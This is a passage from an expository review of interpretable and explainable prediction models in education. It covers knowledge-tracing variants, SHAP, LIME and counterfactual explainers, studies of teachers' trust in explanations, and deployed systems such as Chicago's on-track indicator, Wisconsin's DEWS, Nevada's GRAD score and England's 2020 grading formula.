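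If ε is 0, this is ordinary DKT. With a larger ε, training pushes the hidden state toward values whose weighted sum matches the IRT ability. Suppose IRT estimates a student's ability at 0.5 and the network's last estimate is 1.3. If the distance is the squared difference and ε is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it along with the prediction errors.

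| AUC | Students | IRT | DKT | RegKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions test | 535 | 0.656 | 0.879 | 0.889 |
| ASSISTments 2009–10, 500 most-used questions | about 2,675 | 0.666 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| RoboMission (programming) | over 20,000 | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.838 |

RegKT beat DKT on all three data sets, though by very little on the largest. This is consistent with the idea that pulling a network toward a simple model helps most when there are few students, because it keeps the network from fitting noise in their answers. The version of IRT in the table treats ability as fixed, which may be why it looks weak. Wilson and colleagues updated the ability estimate after every answer and found that IRT could match DKT.

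Deep-IRT uses its estimate of a student's ability to compute the prediction, whereas RegKT produces the estimate and the prediction as separate outputs of the same hidden state. If a teacher raised the ability estimate, the predicted probability would therefore change in Deep-IRT but not in RegKT. RegKT's estimate may still summarize the student well, and Girard and colleagues suggest using it for learning curves and teachers' dashboards, but it does not show how the network reached its prediction.

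Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIKT*, compute the prediction from numbers a teacher can read. Their model estimates a mastery level between 0 and 1 for each skill, turns it into a probability of success on that skill, and multiplies the probabilities. If an exercise needs fractions and decimals, and Mia's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, her chance of getting it right is 0.54. A teacher can see that decimals are her weaker skill. The loss function contains the rule that better mastery of a skill should never lower the chance of success, and training adds a penalty whenever the network breaks it. Training also adds penalties if a mastery of 0 does not lead to a probability near 0, or a mastery of 1 to a probability near 1.

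DIKT had the highest AUC on all three data sets: 0.827 on ASSISTments 2009–10, 0.793 on ASSISTments 2017 and 0.849 on an algebra tutor's records from 2005. DKT had 0.756, 0.718 and 0.815. If the result holds, a model that bases its predictions on readable skill estimates can predict better than one without them. There are two reasons to wait for a replication, however. DKT's 0.718 is well below the 0.770 that Gervet and colleagues measured on ASSISTments 2017. Also, when Wu and colleagues removed DIKT's penalty for breaking the mastery rule, its AUC on ASSISTments 2009–10 dropped to 0.678, far below that of plain DKT. A single rule is unlikely to raise AUC by 0.15, so the training may be fragile.

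As written, the equations compute each skill's rates of growth and forgetting from the hidden state after the last answer in a student's record, then use those rates to estimate mastery at every earlier point. If the software does the same during testing, the model has already processed the answers it is supposed to predict, which would be a form of leakage.

Berthon and van der Schaar's language bottleneck model, proposed in 2025, describes a student's knowledge in words instead of numbers. One language model reads the student's past answers and writes a short summary of what the student knows and gets wrong. A second language model predicts the student's answers from this summary alone. For a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, the summary might describe that habit in one sentence, as BUGGY's diagnosis would have. A summary that leaves out something important leads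 to worse predictions, and training can use those errors to improve the first model. A teacher can also correct the summary and get a new prediction. However, neither language model is transparent, so the reasons for the first model's summary and the second model's predictions remain hidden.

### What stays opaque

After training, KBANN can turn its network back into something like rules. For the AutoThinking players, it produced six weighted sums. The one for programming skills adds 2.63 times the use of debugging, 2.34 times simulation, 1.08 times functions and several smaller terms, and the skills count as present if the total exceeds 8.52. This looks more like a regression than a rule, and a reader has to work through five such sums to get to the one that predicts the score.

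Hooshyar and colleagues conclude from these sums that the network followed their rules, since programming skills and concepts both count towards a high score. But the largest weights in the final sum, 2.42 each, belong to two spare neurons that are not part of any rule. Programming skills have a weight of 2.00 and concepts 0.83. The two spare neurons respond mainly to cheese, and in both of them the use of functions counts against the player. The network therefore kept the connections that the researchers had built in, but training added a second path that bypasses them. Extraction was useful here because it revealed this second path, but it also showed that a network does not necessarily rely on a rule built into it.

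The labels on the neurons can also mislead. In the Estonian model for conceptual mathematics, the neuron called "motivation" also drew on pupils' confidence about the words they had learned and on a memory strategy, which the rules had placed under other headings. Hooshyar and colleagues treat this as a possible discovery about how pupils learn, but it could equally mean that the neuron no longer represented motivation after training. They named a spare neuron in the same model "thinking level and information processing" based on the inputs with the largest weights. One of these inputs was gender, which they had criticised the ordinary neural network for relying on.

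The extracted explanation also depended on how low performers were defined. When they were defined as pupils below the average, what pupils had learned during the assessment mattered most for factual mathematics, and cognition mattered least of the four groups of predictors. When they were defined as the bottom quarter, cognition mattered most. Perhaps different things hold back the weakest pupils, but with only a few hundred children in the training data, the order might also change if training started from other random values. Training the network twenty times from different starting values and comparing the results would help to distinguish these explanations.

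Responsible-DKT is easier to follow in one respect, because its rules keep their meaning. When the non-mastery rule is triggered, a teacher knows that the pupil made three mistakes and can find out how far this lowered the prediction. The researchers also draw a diagram of the complete path from a pupil's answers to a prediction, but to make it legible they shrank the model's 16-number descriptions of each question and skill to a single number and used one recurrent layer instead of two. Readers can inspect every step of the full model, as they can every weight in ordinary DKT, but the recurrent part is no easier to interpret in Responsible-DKT than in ordinary DKT.

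*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) studies models that keep the rules and the black box separate, using a short rule list for some people and the black box for everyone else. For example, a college might use rules to flag students with three failed courses and clear those with none, and use a random forest for the rest. A rule fully and accurately explains the prediction for each student it covers, but the other students get no more explanation than the forest alone would give them.

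Dividing students between rules and a black box can be unfair in a way that accuracy figures do not show. If the rules cover 80% of full-time students and 50% of part-time students, part-time students are much more likely to get a decision that nobody can explain to them. Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this unfairness as the difference in coverage between groups, which is 30 percentage points in this example. On standard fairness data sets, they found large differences when the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of people. Requiring similar coverage for every group reduced the differences with little loss of accuracy. The Rashomon effect applies here too, since another combination with nearly the same accuracy may cover different people.

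## Experiments on explanations: are they accurate, and do they help people?

In the mixed system that Jabbar Zare and colleagues studied, some students get a rule and others get only a black box's prediction. The usual proposal for the second group is to keep the black box for its accuracy and have a second program produce a post-hoc explanation. In *Individualized Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Saqr and López-Pernas consider a teacher who wants to know why the software flagged a particular student. Rudin would replace black boxes instead of explaining them, but many education researchers have chosen to explain them. Researchers can test whether these explanations describe the model accurately and whether they help people make better decisions.

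### One student, three explanations

Judging an explanation is easiest when one already knows what the model does. Suppose that, unknown to the college using it, a black-box model has learned to predict dropout risk from only two factors: whether a student has missed more than 10% of classes and whether at least two assignments are overdue.

| | Up to date with work | Behind with work |
|---|---|---|
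| Good attendance | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Poor attendance | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Ana has missed 15% of her classes and has three assignments overdue, so her risk is 0.80.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the difference between Ana's risk and the average risk. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose half the students have poor attendance, half are behind with work, and the two are unrelated. The average risk is then 0.35. To see what Ana's attendance contributes alone, SHAP fills in the other fact from randomly chosen students, which gives an average prediction of 0.50. Her overdue work alone gives 0.55. Each fact's share is the amount it adds to the prediction, averaged over the two orders in which one could add the facts:

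attendance = ½(0.50 − 0.35) + ½(0.80 − 0.55) = 0.20

overdue work = ½(0.55 − 0.35) + ½(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.25

The average plus the two shares comes to exactly 0.80. But an adviser could easily misread the attendance share of 0.20 as the amount Ana's risk would fall if her attendance were good. Her risk would fall by 0.50, to 0.30. The shares also depend on the other students. If only a quarter of them had each problem, Ana's shares would be 0.26 and 0.34, although neither she nor the model had changed.

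Filling in facts from other students can also create students who could not exist, such as one who has attempted no quizzes but spends twelve minutes on each attempt. *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, 2025) lists such unrealistic cases among SHAP's weaknesses.

LIME, from 2016, generates artificial students who resemble Ana, runs the black box on them, and fits a simple model to the predictions, usually a weighted sum. The artificial students most like Ana count most in the fit. The weights in the sum are the explanation, and they depend on how far the artificial students may differ from Ana, a range that someone must choose or leave at the program's default. If the artificial students have all missed between 13% and 17% of classes, they are all poor attenders, so the fitted line is flat and attendance gets a weight of zero. If they range evenly from 5%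 to 25% and count equally, the line rises by about 0.028 for each percentage point of absence.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered the decision. If the college flags students with a risk above 0.50, Ana would escape the flag by handing in two of her three overdue assignments. She could also escape it by attending all of the next 30 classes, which would bring her absences down to 9 out of 90, or exactly 10%. The first is plainly better advice, so researchers often restrict the search for counterfactuals to things a student can reasonably change. Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues describe a system for a digital literacy course that searched for the levels of engagement and use of course material with the lowest predicted risk. It kept assessments fixed because every student has to take them.

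Following such advice changes a student's prediction but may not change the outcome. If the model predicts better outcomes for students who log in often, a student can follow the advice by logging in more often and learn nothing. SHAP and LIME have the same limit because they describe the model rather than the causes of dropout.

### How far the explainers agree

Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, ran five explainers on the same neural networks, which predicted who would pass five online courses at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each network used 42 measures of a student's behaviour for every week of the course. The explainers were LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two methods based on counterfactuals. One of these, DiCE, looks for small changes that would flip the prediction. The other, CEM, looks for what must stay absent if the prediction is to stay the same.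 The researchers applied all five to 100 students per course, half of whom had passed, and converted the results into importance scores from 0 to 1. (The counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student, so explaining a thousand predictions one after another would take three weeks.)

For a signal processing course, the five explainers' lists of the top five measures contained 13 different measures, where complete agreement would have given 5 and complete disagreement 25. The two versions of SHAP gave very similar results, as they should. LIME assigned all the importance to the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in week 1, so a teacher deciding when to step in would reach different conclusions depending on which one they used. When the researchers compared all five courses, the scores clustered by explainer and not by course, which suggests that the explanations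 reflected the explainer at least as much as the course.

Some of this disagreement comes from settings. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up on nine courses, notes that LIME reports at most ten inputs by default. A ten-week course with 42 weekly measures has 420 inputs, so LIME gives at least 410 of them a score of zero, and its scores will differ from those of any method that spreads importance widely. But the first study also hid some disagreements by removing plus and minus signs before comparing scores. In the follow-up, LIME treated looking at quizzes early as a sign of success, while SHAP treated it as a sign of failure.

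The best defence of explanation methods when they disagree is that they calculate different things. For Ana, SHAP gives attendance a share of 0.20, LIME with a narrow range gives it a weight of zero, and a counterfactual may not include it at all. All three are correct about the same model. Two methods can even give the same feature opposite signs and both be right. A student who studies 50 hours a week may have better predicted results than the average student, so SHAP gives those hours a positive value. If studying slightly less would improve the prediction, LIME gives them a negative weight.

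This defence only helps people who know which quantity they are seeing. A bar chart headed "reasons for this prediction" looks much the same whether SHAP or LIME produced it. Swamy and colleagues urge data scientists to choose an explainer to suit the task, which seems right. For instance, a counterfactual suits a student who wants to know what to do next, and SHAP suits a teacher who wants to know how a student differs from the rest of the class.

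### Tests against a known answer

To test whether an explanation is accurate, researchers need to know what the model does, and with a black box they usually don't. They can't rely on agreement between explainers instead, because explainers can agree and share the same error, or disagree and all be accurate.

Swamy and colleagues tried checking explanations against the curriculum instead. In the signal-processing course, week 5 builds on week 4, and week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6. The researchers trained networks to predict whether a student would score above average on the assignments for weeks 5 and 9, then checked whether three of the explainers gave weight to the earlier weeks. For week 5, all three gave some weight to week 4. For week 9, LIME missed the earlier weeks and the other two gave them only a little weight. But the networks may not have used those weeks, as the researchers acknowledge,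 so the explainers may have correctly shown that the networks relied on recent behaviour.

LIME's figures for AutoThinking, the maze game, show how hard an explanation can be to check. Hooshyar and colleagues used LIME to support their conclusion that the ordinary network depended on cheese. They published its explanations for three players who scored low after the network had predicted, with complete confidence, that they would score high. For the first player, collecting small cheese counted 0.465 towards a high score and using plain arrow moves 0.204. But hitting walls counted 0.581 against and using conditions 0.162 against, so the four contributions sum to slightly less than zero. The network's certainty must have come from something else, perhaps LIME's constant term or inputs left off the list. The figures for the other two players were almost identical, although the first had hit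 walls nine times and the second only twice. Cheese was so strongly correlated with the score that the network very probably did use it, but these explanations reveal little about why its prediction was wrong for any one player.

In 2024 Hooshyar and Yang tested explainers on a program whose rules they knew. According to a summary by Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, the two researchers extracted the rules from a neural-symbolic network trained on data from an educational game, then applied SHAP, LIME and other explainers to a program that predicts from those rules. The explainers often gave importance to less relevant inputs and left out or distorted others. This is stronger evidence of inaccuracy than disagreement between explainers, because the researchers could compare each explanation with the rules behind the prediction.

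How much of the mismatch is error depends on how one reads importance from a rule. In a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, an input's SHAP share is

weight × (student's value − average value)

If debugging has a weight of 2 and the average player debugs once, a player who also debugs once gets a share of zero. Both figures are correct, because debugging has a large weight in the rule but does not make this player's prediction differ from the average. LIME and SHAP would look unfaithful to someone who expected them to reproduce the weights.

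In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) tested post-hoc explanation methods on text classifiers and found that lists of important features were more faithful than rules. The rules they tested were post-hoc approximations of the models, whereas Hooshyar and Yang's rules made the predictions.

*explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*, a 2023 post on a statistics blog, notes that SHAP is provably correct for models that add up a separate effect for each input. But people can read such a model without SHAP. Ana's model is hard to summarise because its two inputs have a much larger effect together than separately, and SHAP has to divide the joint effect between them.

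### Trust in a false explanation

The same post raises the pragmatic argument that an explanation that means very little might still be worth having if people make better decisions with it. Accuracy is then secondary, and the choice of which outcome to measure is crucial. People may trust an explanation without understanding the model, or understand the model and still accept its mistakes. Stan and colleagues reviewed work on symbolic explanation from January 2017 to June 2025 and found few studies with human participants.

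Swamy and colleagues' follow-up measured trust. They interviewed 26 university teachers of science and engineering, five of them as a pilot. Each of the other 21 considered two courses and saw three unlabelled explanations of what distinguished students who passed from those who failed. One came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers had deliberately spoiled the third by switching some signs of passing into signs of failing. Converted from percentages, the teachers' choices of the most trustworthy explanation were:

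| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped classroom (lectures watched before class) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The teachers trusted the false explanation in 12 of 42 choices, compared with the 14 expected if they had picked at random. Only three of the 21 teachers trusted the same method for both courses.

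Swamy and colleagues suggest that teachers chose the explanations that matched their existing beliefs. This is plausible, since the teachers had no other way to check an explanation, but the evidence is weak. Before seeing the explanations, the teachers had named the features they thought most important, and these matched the explanation they later trusted in only about a quarter of cases. The spoiled explanation could also still highlight sensible features while getting their direction wrong.

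In the same interviews, 18 of the 21 teachers used the explanations to come up with at least one way to improve a course, such as shorter videos or a more even spread of problems. The interviews measured perceived usefulness, and nobody tried the ideas on students. There was also no comparison group of teachers without explanations, and an experienced teacher could probably suggest shorter videos anyway.

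### Explanations written by language models

Language models can turn a chart into a paragraph, which may be easier to read. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) showed twelve people with university teaching experience a dashboard of simulated students' skills, estimated by Performance Factors Analysis. Each participant saw the dashboard without explanations, with explanations by teachers, and with explanations by Qwen 32B, a fairly small language model.

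Participants were most satisfied with the language model's text. They rated its explanations of students' skills 1.34 standard deviations higher than the teachers' explanations, and its advice on what to study next 0.95 standard deviations higher. Both differences are large, but with twelve participants their exact size is uncertain. Participants rated their understanding of the system's purpose about the same for all three versions. The researchers describe the language model's text as more extensive and detailed, and acknowledge that the teachers' text had flaws, so the ratings may partly reflect length and polish.

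The questionnaires measured satisfaction and trust, not whether the explanations were correct or helped students learn more. The students who would use the dashboard did not take part. Because PFA is transparent, a teacher could check the dashboard's text against the model's counts and weights. If the text attributed a low estimate to recent mistakes, for example, the teacher could see that this was false, because PFA ignores the order of the answers. A teacher could not check an explanation of a neural network this way, and a fluent paragraph might be even harder to doubt than the false charts that teachers accepted in Swamy and colleagues' study.

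### Clear models and overlooked mistakes

The most careful test of whether transparency improves decisions comes from outside education. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online used a model to help estimate the prices of New York apartments. In the first three, the model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model. No participants received SHAP or LIME explanations.

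The researchers measured understanding by asking people to guess what the model would predict. People who saw the formula with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, guessed best. Those who saw the formula with eight inputs guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. In Bell and colleagues' survey, readable models did not help school staff on a similar task. Practice may be one reason for the difference, because the apartment group first worked through ten examples, whereas Bell's participants had one attempt per system.

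Better understanding did not lead to better use of the model. In the first experiment, people with the two-input formula said they were slightly more confident in the model than people with the eight-input black box, but they did not follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better if they had accepted the predictions unchanged.

The third experiment measured the influence of the model's advice more directly, by collecting each person's estimate before and after they saw the prediction:

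weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If a teacher estimates a student's risk at 40%, the software predicts 60% and the teacher settles on 50%, the teacher has given the software's prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave the two-input formula no more weight than the eight-input black box. Labeling the black box's predictions "model" or "human expert" also made no difference to the weight.

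The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom whatever the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people made their own estimates first, and returned in the fourth, where they again saw the prediction first. But when a message pointed out the odd combination of rooms, both groups corrected the model more and no longer differed reliably.

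The researchers think the formula gave people so much to look at that they missed what was strange about the apartment. An adviser might similarly study the chart of Ana's risk factors and overlook the note about her hospital stay. Two of the researchers' proposed remedies would be cheap for a college to try: having advisers record their own judgement before they see the prediction, and having the software warn them when a student is unusual. However, the software can only warn about what is in the data, which may not include the hospital stay.

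Teachers may behave differently from these participants because they know their students, while few people have seen a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The experiments also tested only people judging one case at a time. The researchers found the model's weakness by reading its formula, then used that weakness to design the misleading apartment. Someone who checks a model before a school adopts it has time to look for weaknesses in the same way, so a readable model may help that person even if it distracts the adviser.

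A similar experiment with advisers would be fairly easy to run. A college could use records of past students, whose outcomes it already knows, and randomly assign advisers to see a prediction alone, a prediction with a SHAP chart, or a readable model. It would mainly measure how often advisers accept false flags and how often they reject correct ones. If advisers accepted 40% of false flags without reasons and 30% with them, the college would need about 350 judgements of false flags in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each adviser made many judgements, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

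## Observation of systems used in schools and universities

Schools seldom run an experiment like that before they adopt a system. Most of what researchers know about prediction in everyday use comes from district records, state budgets and documents that reporters requested. This evidence is weaker than an experiment at showing what caused an outcome, but it covers what benchmarks leave out, such as who can see the model and what staff do with its output.

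| System | Model | Who could see how it worked | What it predicted | What followed | How we know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago's on-track indicator | rule with two conditions | everyone | graduation | far more students met the rule | researchers with access to district records |
| Wisconsin's early warning system | average of several machine-learned models | anyone who read the technical article | graduation on time | no clear rise in graduation | comparison of similar students with different labels |
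| Nevada's GRAD score | commercial score of unknown type | only the company | graduation on time | fewer pupils funded, with more money each | state records and news reports |
| England's 2020 grades | statistical formula | everyone, but only from results day | exam grades | withdrawal after four days | the regulator's own report |
| EAB's Navigate | commercial score | the company, and universities in part | success at university | some universities removed race | public-records requests |

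### Chicago's two conditions

Researchers at the University of Chicago devised the on-track indicator in 1999, and Allensworth and Easton (2005) set out its rule in full. Ninth-graders are on track if they finish the year with at least five full-year credits and have failed no more than one semester of a core subject (English, mathematics, science or social studies). A full-year course is worth one credit. A student who takes seven full-year courses and fails one semester of English and one of mathematics still earns six credits, but is off track because of the two failures.

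Among students who started high school in 1999, 81% of those on track graduated within four years, compared with 22% of those off track. About 60% of ninth-graders were on track in this period, so predicting that only on-track students would graduate is correct for about 80% of all students, the same figure given in a Shanker Institute paper. Predicting that every student would graduate is correct for about 57%. Treated as a ranking with only two levels, the on-track rule has an AUC of about 0.79.

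The rule also adds a lot to what schools knew when the students arrived. Among students with the weakest eighth-grade test scores, 68% of those on track in ninth grade graduated, compared with only 37% of off-track students with the strongest scores. When Allensworth and Easton compared students in the same school with similar test scores, family income, race, sex and age, the graduation rates of on-track and off-track students still differed by 55 percentage points.

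Graduation rates differ widely within each of the rule's two groups. Of students with exactly five credits, 40% graduated in four years, compared with about 71% of those with six credits and 85% of those with seven or more. Graduation required 24 credits, so a student with five was already behind. According to the To&Through Project's *Key Points in Ninth Grade On-Track Work* (2025), the district's stricter 2024 definition requires 6.5 credits and no more than one failed semester in any course. A model with more inputs could have used these differences from the start, as could a teacher with a table of graduation rates by number of credits.

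Schools used the indicator to find failing students while there was still time to help them. The researchers sent elementary schools reports on how their former pupils were doing, and from 2002–03 the district included on-track rates when it evaluated high schools. The district's policy gave teachers a reason to pass students who had not learned the material, since everybody knew which grade would change a student's status. Allensworth and Easton warned against this. The on-track rate (with first-year dropouts counted as off track) rose from 59% to 62% in the first year of the policy and fell to 58% in the next. They think the rise may partly reflect pressure on schools, but note that this class had also lost its weakest pupils, whom the district had held back in third grade.

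The University of Chicago's *Improvements When High Schools Focus on Ninth Grade* (2014) reports a much larger rise later, of 25 percentage points between 2007 and 2013. The Consortium on Chicago School Research's *Preventable Failure* (2014) estimates that this put about 6,900 more students on track each year, and reports improvements for both sexes, all racial groups and all levels of earlier achievement.

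If getting on track raised a student's chance of graduating by the full 55 points, 25 more on-track students in every hundred would mean about 14 more graduates. If teachers had only become more lenient, there could be no additional graduates. The on-track rate would rise by the same amount in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Chicago's graduation rate rose over the following years, but the effort covered the whole city and other policies also changed, so the indicator's exact contribution is unknown.

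### Wisconsin's accurate ranking

Wisconsin wanted warnings before ninth grade, so its Department of Public Instruction ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023. The system gave schools a risk score for every student in grades six to nine. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that DEWS used more than 40 facts about each student. According to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020), the system tried many candidate models, chose some of the best and averaged them. Jared Knowles, who built DEWS, described the method publicly in a 2015 article, but the system was still hard to follow because it was complicated.

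In 2023, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated nearly a decade of predictions from Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They found that DEWS accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. To estimate whether it helped students, they compared those whose scores were just above or below the cut-offs for its risk labels. These students are nearly alike, so if those with the more serious label graduate more often, the label probably led someone to help them. The results suggest DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they are also compatible with no benefit.

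This method provides little information about students far from the cut-offs. It would also fail to detect a benefit that both groups shared, for example if teachers read the scores and ignored the labels. Still, it provides much better evidence than a rise in the state's overall graduation rate would.

The result may be weak because teachers did nothing in response to the scores, because the help students received did not work, or because teachers already knew which students were in trouble. The state gave schools no instructions on how to act on a score. Nobody systematically recorded what schools did, so researchers cannot tell these explanations apart. Each calls for a different remedy, and a more accurate model would do little to address any of them.

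Teachers may also have had reason to distrust the flags. Todd Feathers reported in The Markup, a news website, that when DEWS predicted that a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White students. DEWS could still have ranked students accurately by risk. About one in ten Wisconsin students does not graduate on time, compared with more than a quarter of those flagged, so flagged students have well over twice the average risk. But a teacher who treats "high risk" as a forecast that a student will not graduate on time will find it wrong for most students with that label.

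Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could direct help just as efficiently without individual scores, using a simple method based only on information about students' surroundings, such as their school and district. Suppose two schools have 100 students each, and 5 students will drop out of School A and 40 out of School B. If the state can help 100 students, it can help everyone in School B and reach 40 of the 45 future dropouts. A perfect forecast for each student would allow it to reach only five more.

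The result depends on how many pupils can be helped. With places for only 45 pupils, help would reach all 45 future dropouts if the forecast were perfect, but only about 18 if pupils in School B were chosen at random. A real model would fall between the two, depending on how well it distinguishes pupils in the same school. Chicago's records distinguished them very well, since the 55-point gap was between students in the same school. But Chicago's rule uses a full year of high-school grades, while Wisconsin began predicting in sixth grade. School-level data may be enough early on, with individual data becoming worth collecting once students start to fail courses.

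### Nevada's secret score

From the 2023–24 school year, Nevada gave schools extra funding for pupils with a low GRAD score, which the software company Infinite Campus calculates to predict whether a pupil will graduate on time. The state had previously given extra funding for every pupil whose family was poor enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. GRAD scores run from 50 to 150 and can change daily. The company's founder told Education Week (2024) that the score works "like a credit score".

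The Nevada Department of Education's *At-Risk Definition History* (2024) lists 75 pieces of data behind the score, including grades, absences, behaviour, postcode and homelessness. A 2024 New York Times story, reprinted in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, also names how often a parent logs in to the school's website as an input. The company keeps the weights secret and has not said publicly what kind of model produces the score, so schools would know just as little about the model even if it were simple.

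The number of at-risk pupils fell by more than three quarters. Sources disagree about the figure before the change, partly because they use different years, and give anything from about 240,000 to 288,000. A table from the Nevada Department of Education shows what happened to the money:

| | Pupils funded as at risk | Total at-risk funding |
|---|---|---|
| Income rule | 271,618 | $66.9 million |
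| GRAD score, 2023–24 | 63,049 | $197.8 million |
| GRAD score, 2024–25 | 60,727 | $200.1 million |

Nevada law defines at-risk pupils as the fifth of pupils most in need of help to graduate, so the model's score determines which pupils are in that fifth but not how large it is. The group would still be a fifth of pupils if every child became twice as likely to graduate. The Times story is therefore wrong to say that the system calculated that the state's earlier estimate of struggling children was far too high. In 2023–24 the lowest fifth contained 97,395 pupils, and the state left out about 34,000 of them because their schools already received more money for them as English learners or as pupils with disabilities.

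Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group that obtained public records about the change, told the state's funding commission that the company had advertised the adjustable cut-off. That is a fair criticism of how Nevada chose the cut-off, but any ranking needs one. Even if the state had published the entire formula, it could still have funded too few children.

Schools gained or lost funding depending on how many of their pupils stayed eligible. By the department's figures, funding per at-risk pupil rose from $243 to $3,137, so a school gained if it kept more than about one in thirteen of its eligible pupils. Carson City's count fell from 2,561 to 289, but its funding rose from about $670,000 to $907,000. At Mater Academy, a group of three charter schools in Las Vegas, the count fell from well over 2,000 to 70. At the statewide rates, its funding would have fallen from at least $486,000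 to about $220,000. Another school had more than 250 low-income pupils, about a dozen of them homeless, and none qualified. Its principal told the Times, "We still don't truly know how it works."

The secrecy caused practical problems. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* describes a report in which some principals did not know what the 75 factors were, and so might not have been recording the right data. A school that leaves a field empty could lose money without knowing why. In Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, a lawmaker who runs a charter school complains that staff can't use the score to decide what help a pupil needs without knowing the weights. The company removed race, gender and country of birth after the first year, "under political pressure", as its founder put it, but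 outsiders cannot check how far the remaining factors stand in for them.

Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, studied which pupils the score selects. It selected 46% of Black pupils and 9% of White pupils. Of the selected pupils, 60% were at the lowest level in the state's English test, compared with 26% of the others. This suggests that the score finds struggling pupils. But Tanner and colleagues assume without testing that the score predicts graduation accurately, so their analysis cannot show whether it predicts graduation better than a pupil's grades and absences do.

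Eligibility under the score was unstable. Of the 63,047 pupils who qualified in one year, 29,408 (47%) no longer qualified in the next. Some had left Nevada's public schools or moved to another funding category, but 16,984 (27%) lost eligibility because of their scores, while 19,055 others gained it for the same reason. Under direct certification, which identifies poor children from their families' use of public assistance, 12% would have lost eligibility through a change in status.

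Turnover can be reasonable, because a score must change to reflect a child's progress. But the cutoff depends on other pupils' scores, so a pupil whose score stays at 72 can lose funding because others' scores have fallen. Turnover also makes budgets hard to plan. Washoe County, which includes Reno, received $4.3 million under the income rule, $15.4 million in the first year of the score and $10.4 million in the second. It still received much more than under the income rule, but it would have had to cut a third of anything it had started with the new money. Educate Nevada Now also objects that a school can lose funding by helping a pupil succeed, though the money then goes to a pupil who looks worse off.

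Nevada still has the system. In March 2024 the Nevada Commission on School Funding voted to drop the fixed fifth and let the State Board of Education decide how many pupils qualify. This requires a change in the law, which in May 2026 was still only a possible topic for a bill. In April 2026 the commission's working group on at-risk funding was waiting for data on what the money had achieved, according to the commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). In *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, Educate Nevada Now argues for direct certification, which it expects to cover 90,000 to 100,000 pupils. Families can understand that rule, but it would fund poor pupils who are doing well and exclude failing pupils whose parents earn slightly too much.

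### England's formula for exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled its school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, still had to produce grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. It asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. Because teachers' grades are generous on average, Ofqual relied mainly on the rankings and on each school's past results.

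In simplified form, the share of a school's pupils who would get a particular grade in a subject was

share = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade. The other terms adjust for differences between year groups: *q* is the share expected from this year's pupils given their exam results at 16, *p* is the share expected from the recent pupils on the same basis, and *r* is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results are known. Pupils then received the school's grades in the order their teacher had ranked them, with the best grades going to those at the top. Anyone with the figures could do all of this by hand.

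Suppose Priya is first in a chemistry class of 20, and her teacher expects her to get an A*, the highest grade. Over the past three years, 60 pupils took chemistry at her school:

| Grade | Past pupils | Share | Pupils in this year's class of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| A | 6 | 10% | 2 |
| B | 18 | 30% | 6 |
| C | 24 | 40% | 8 |
| D | 9 | 15% | 3 |
| E | 3 | 5% | 1 |

If this year's class had the same results at 16 as earlier classes, Priya gets an A, because her school has no A* to award. The pupil in last place gets an E, even if the teacher expected a C. Neither pupil can change this, because their work affects only their rank.

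The adjustment for earlier results may not help Priya either. Suppose her results at 16 were outstanding, and 40% of pupils nationally with such results get an A* in chemistry. She is one of 20 pupils, so this raises the class's expected share of A* grades by 0.40 / 20, or 2 percentage points, which is 0.4 of a pupil and rounds to none.

The school's record is also weak evidence of what its pupils can achieve. If each pupil had a 3% chance of an A*, there would be a 16% chance (0.97⁶⁰) that none of the past 60 got one, and a 46% chance that at least one of this year's 20 would have earned one. The formula does not account for the possibility that the past results reflect bad luck.

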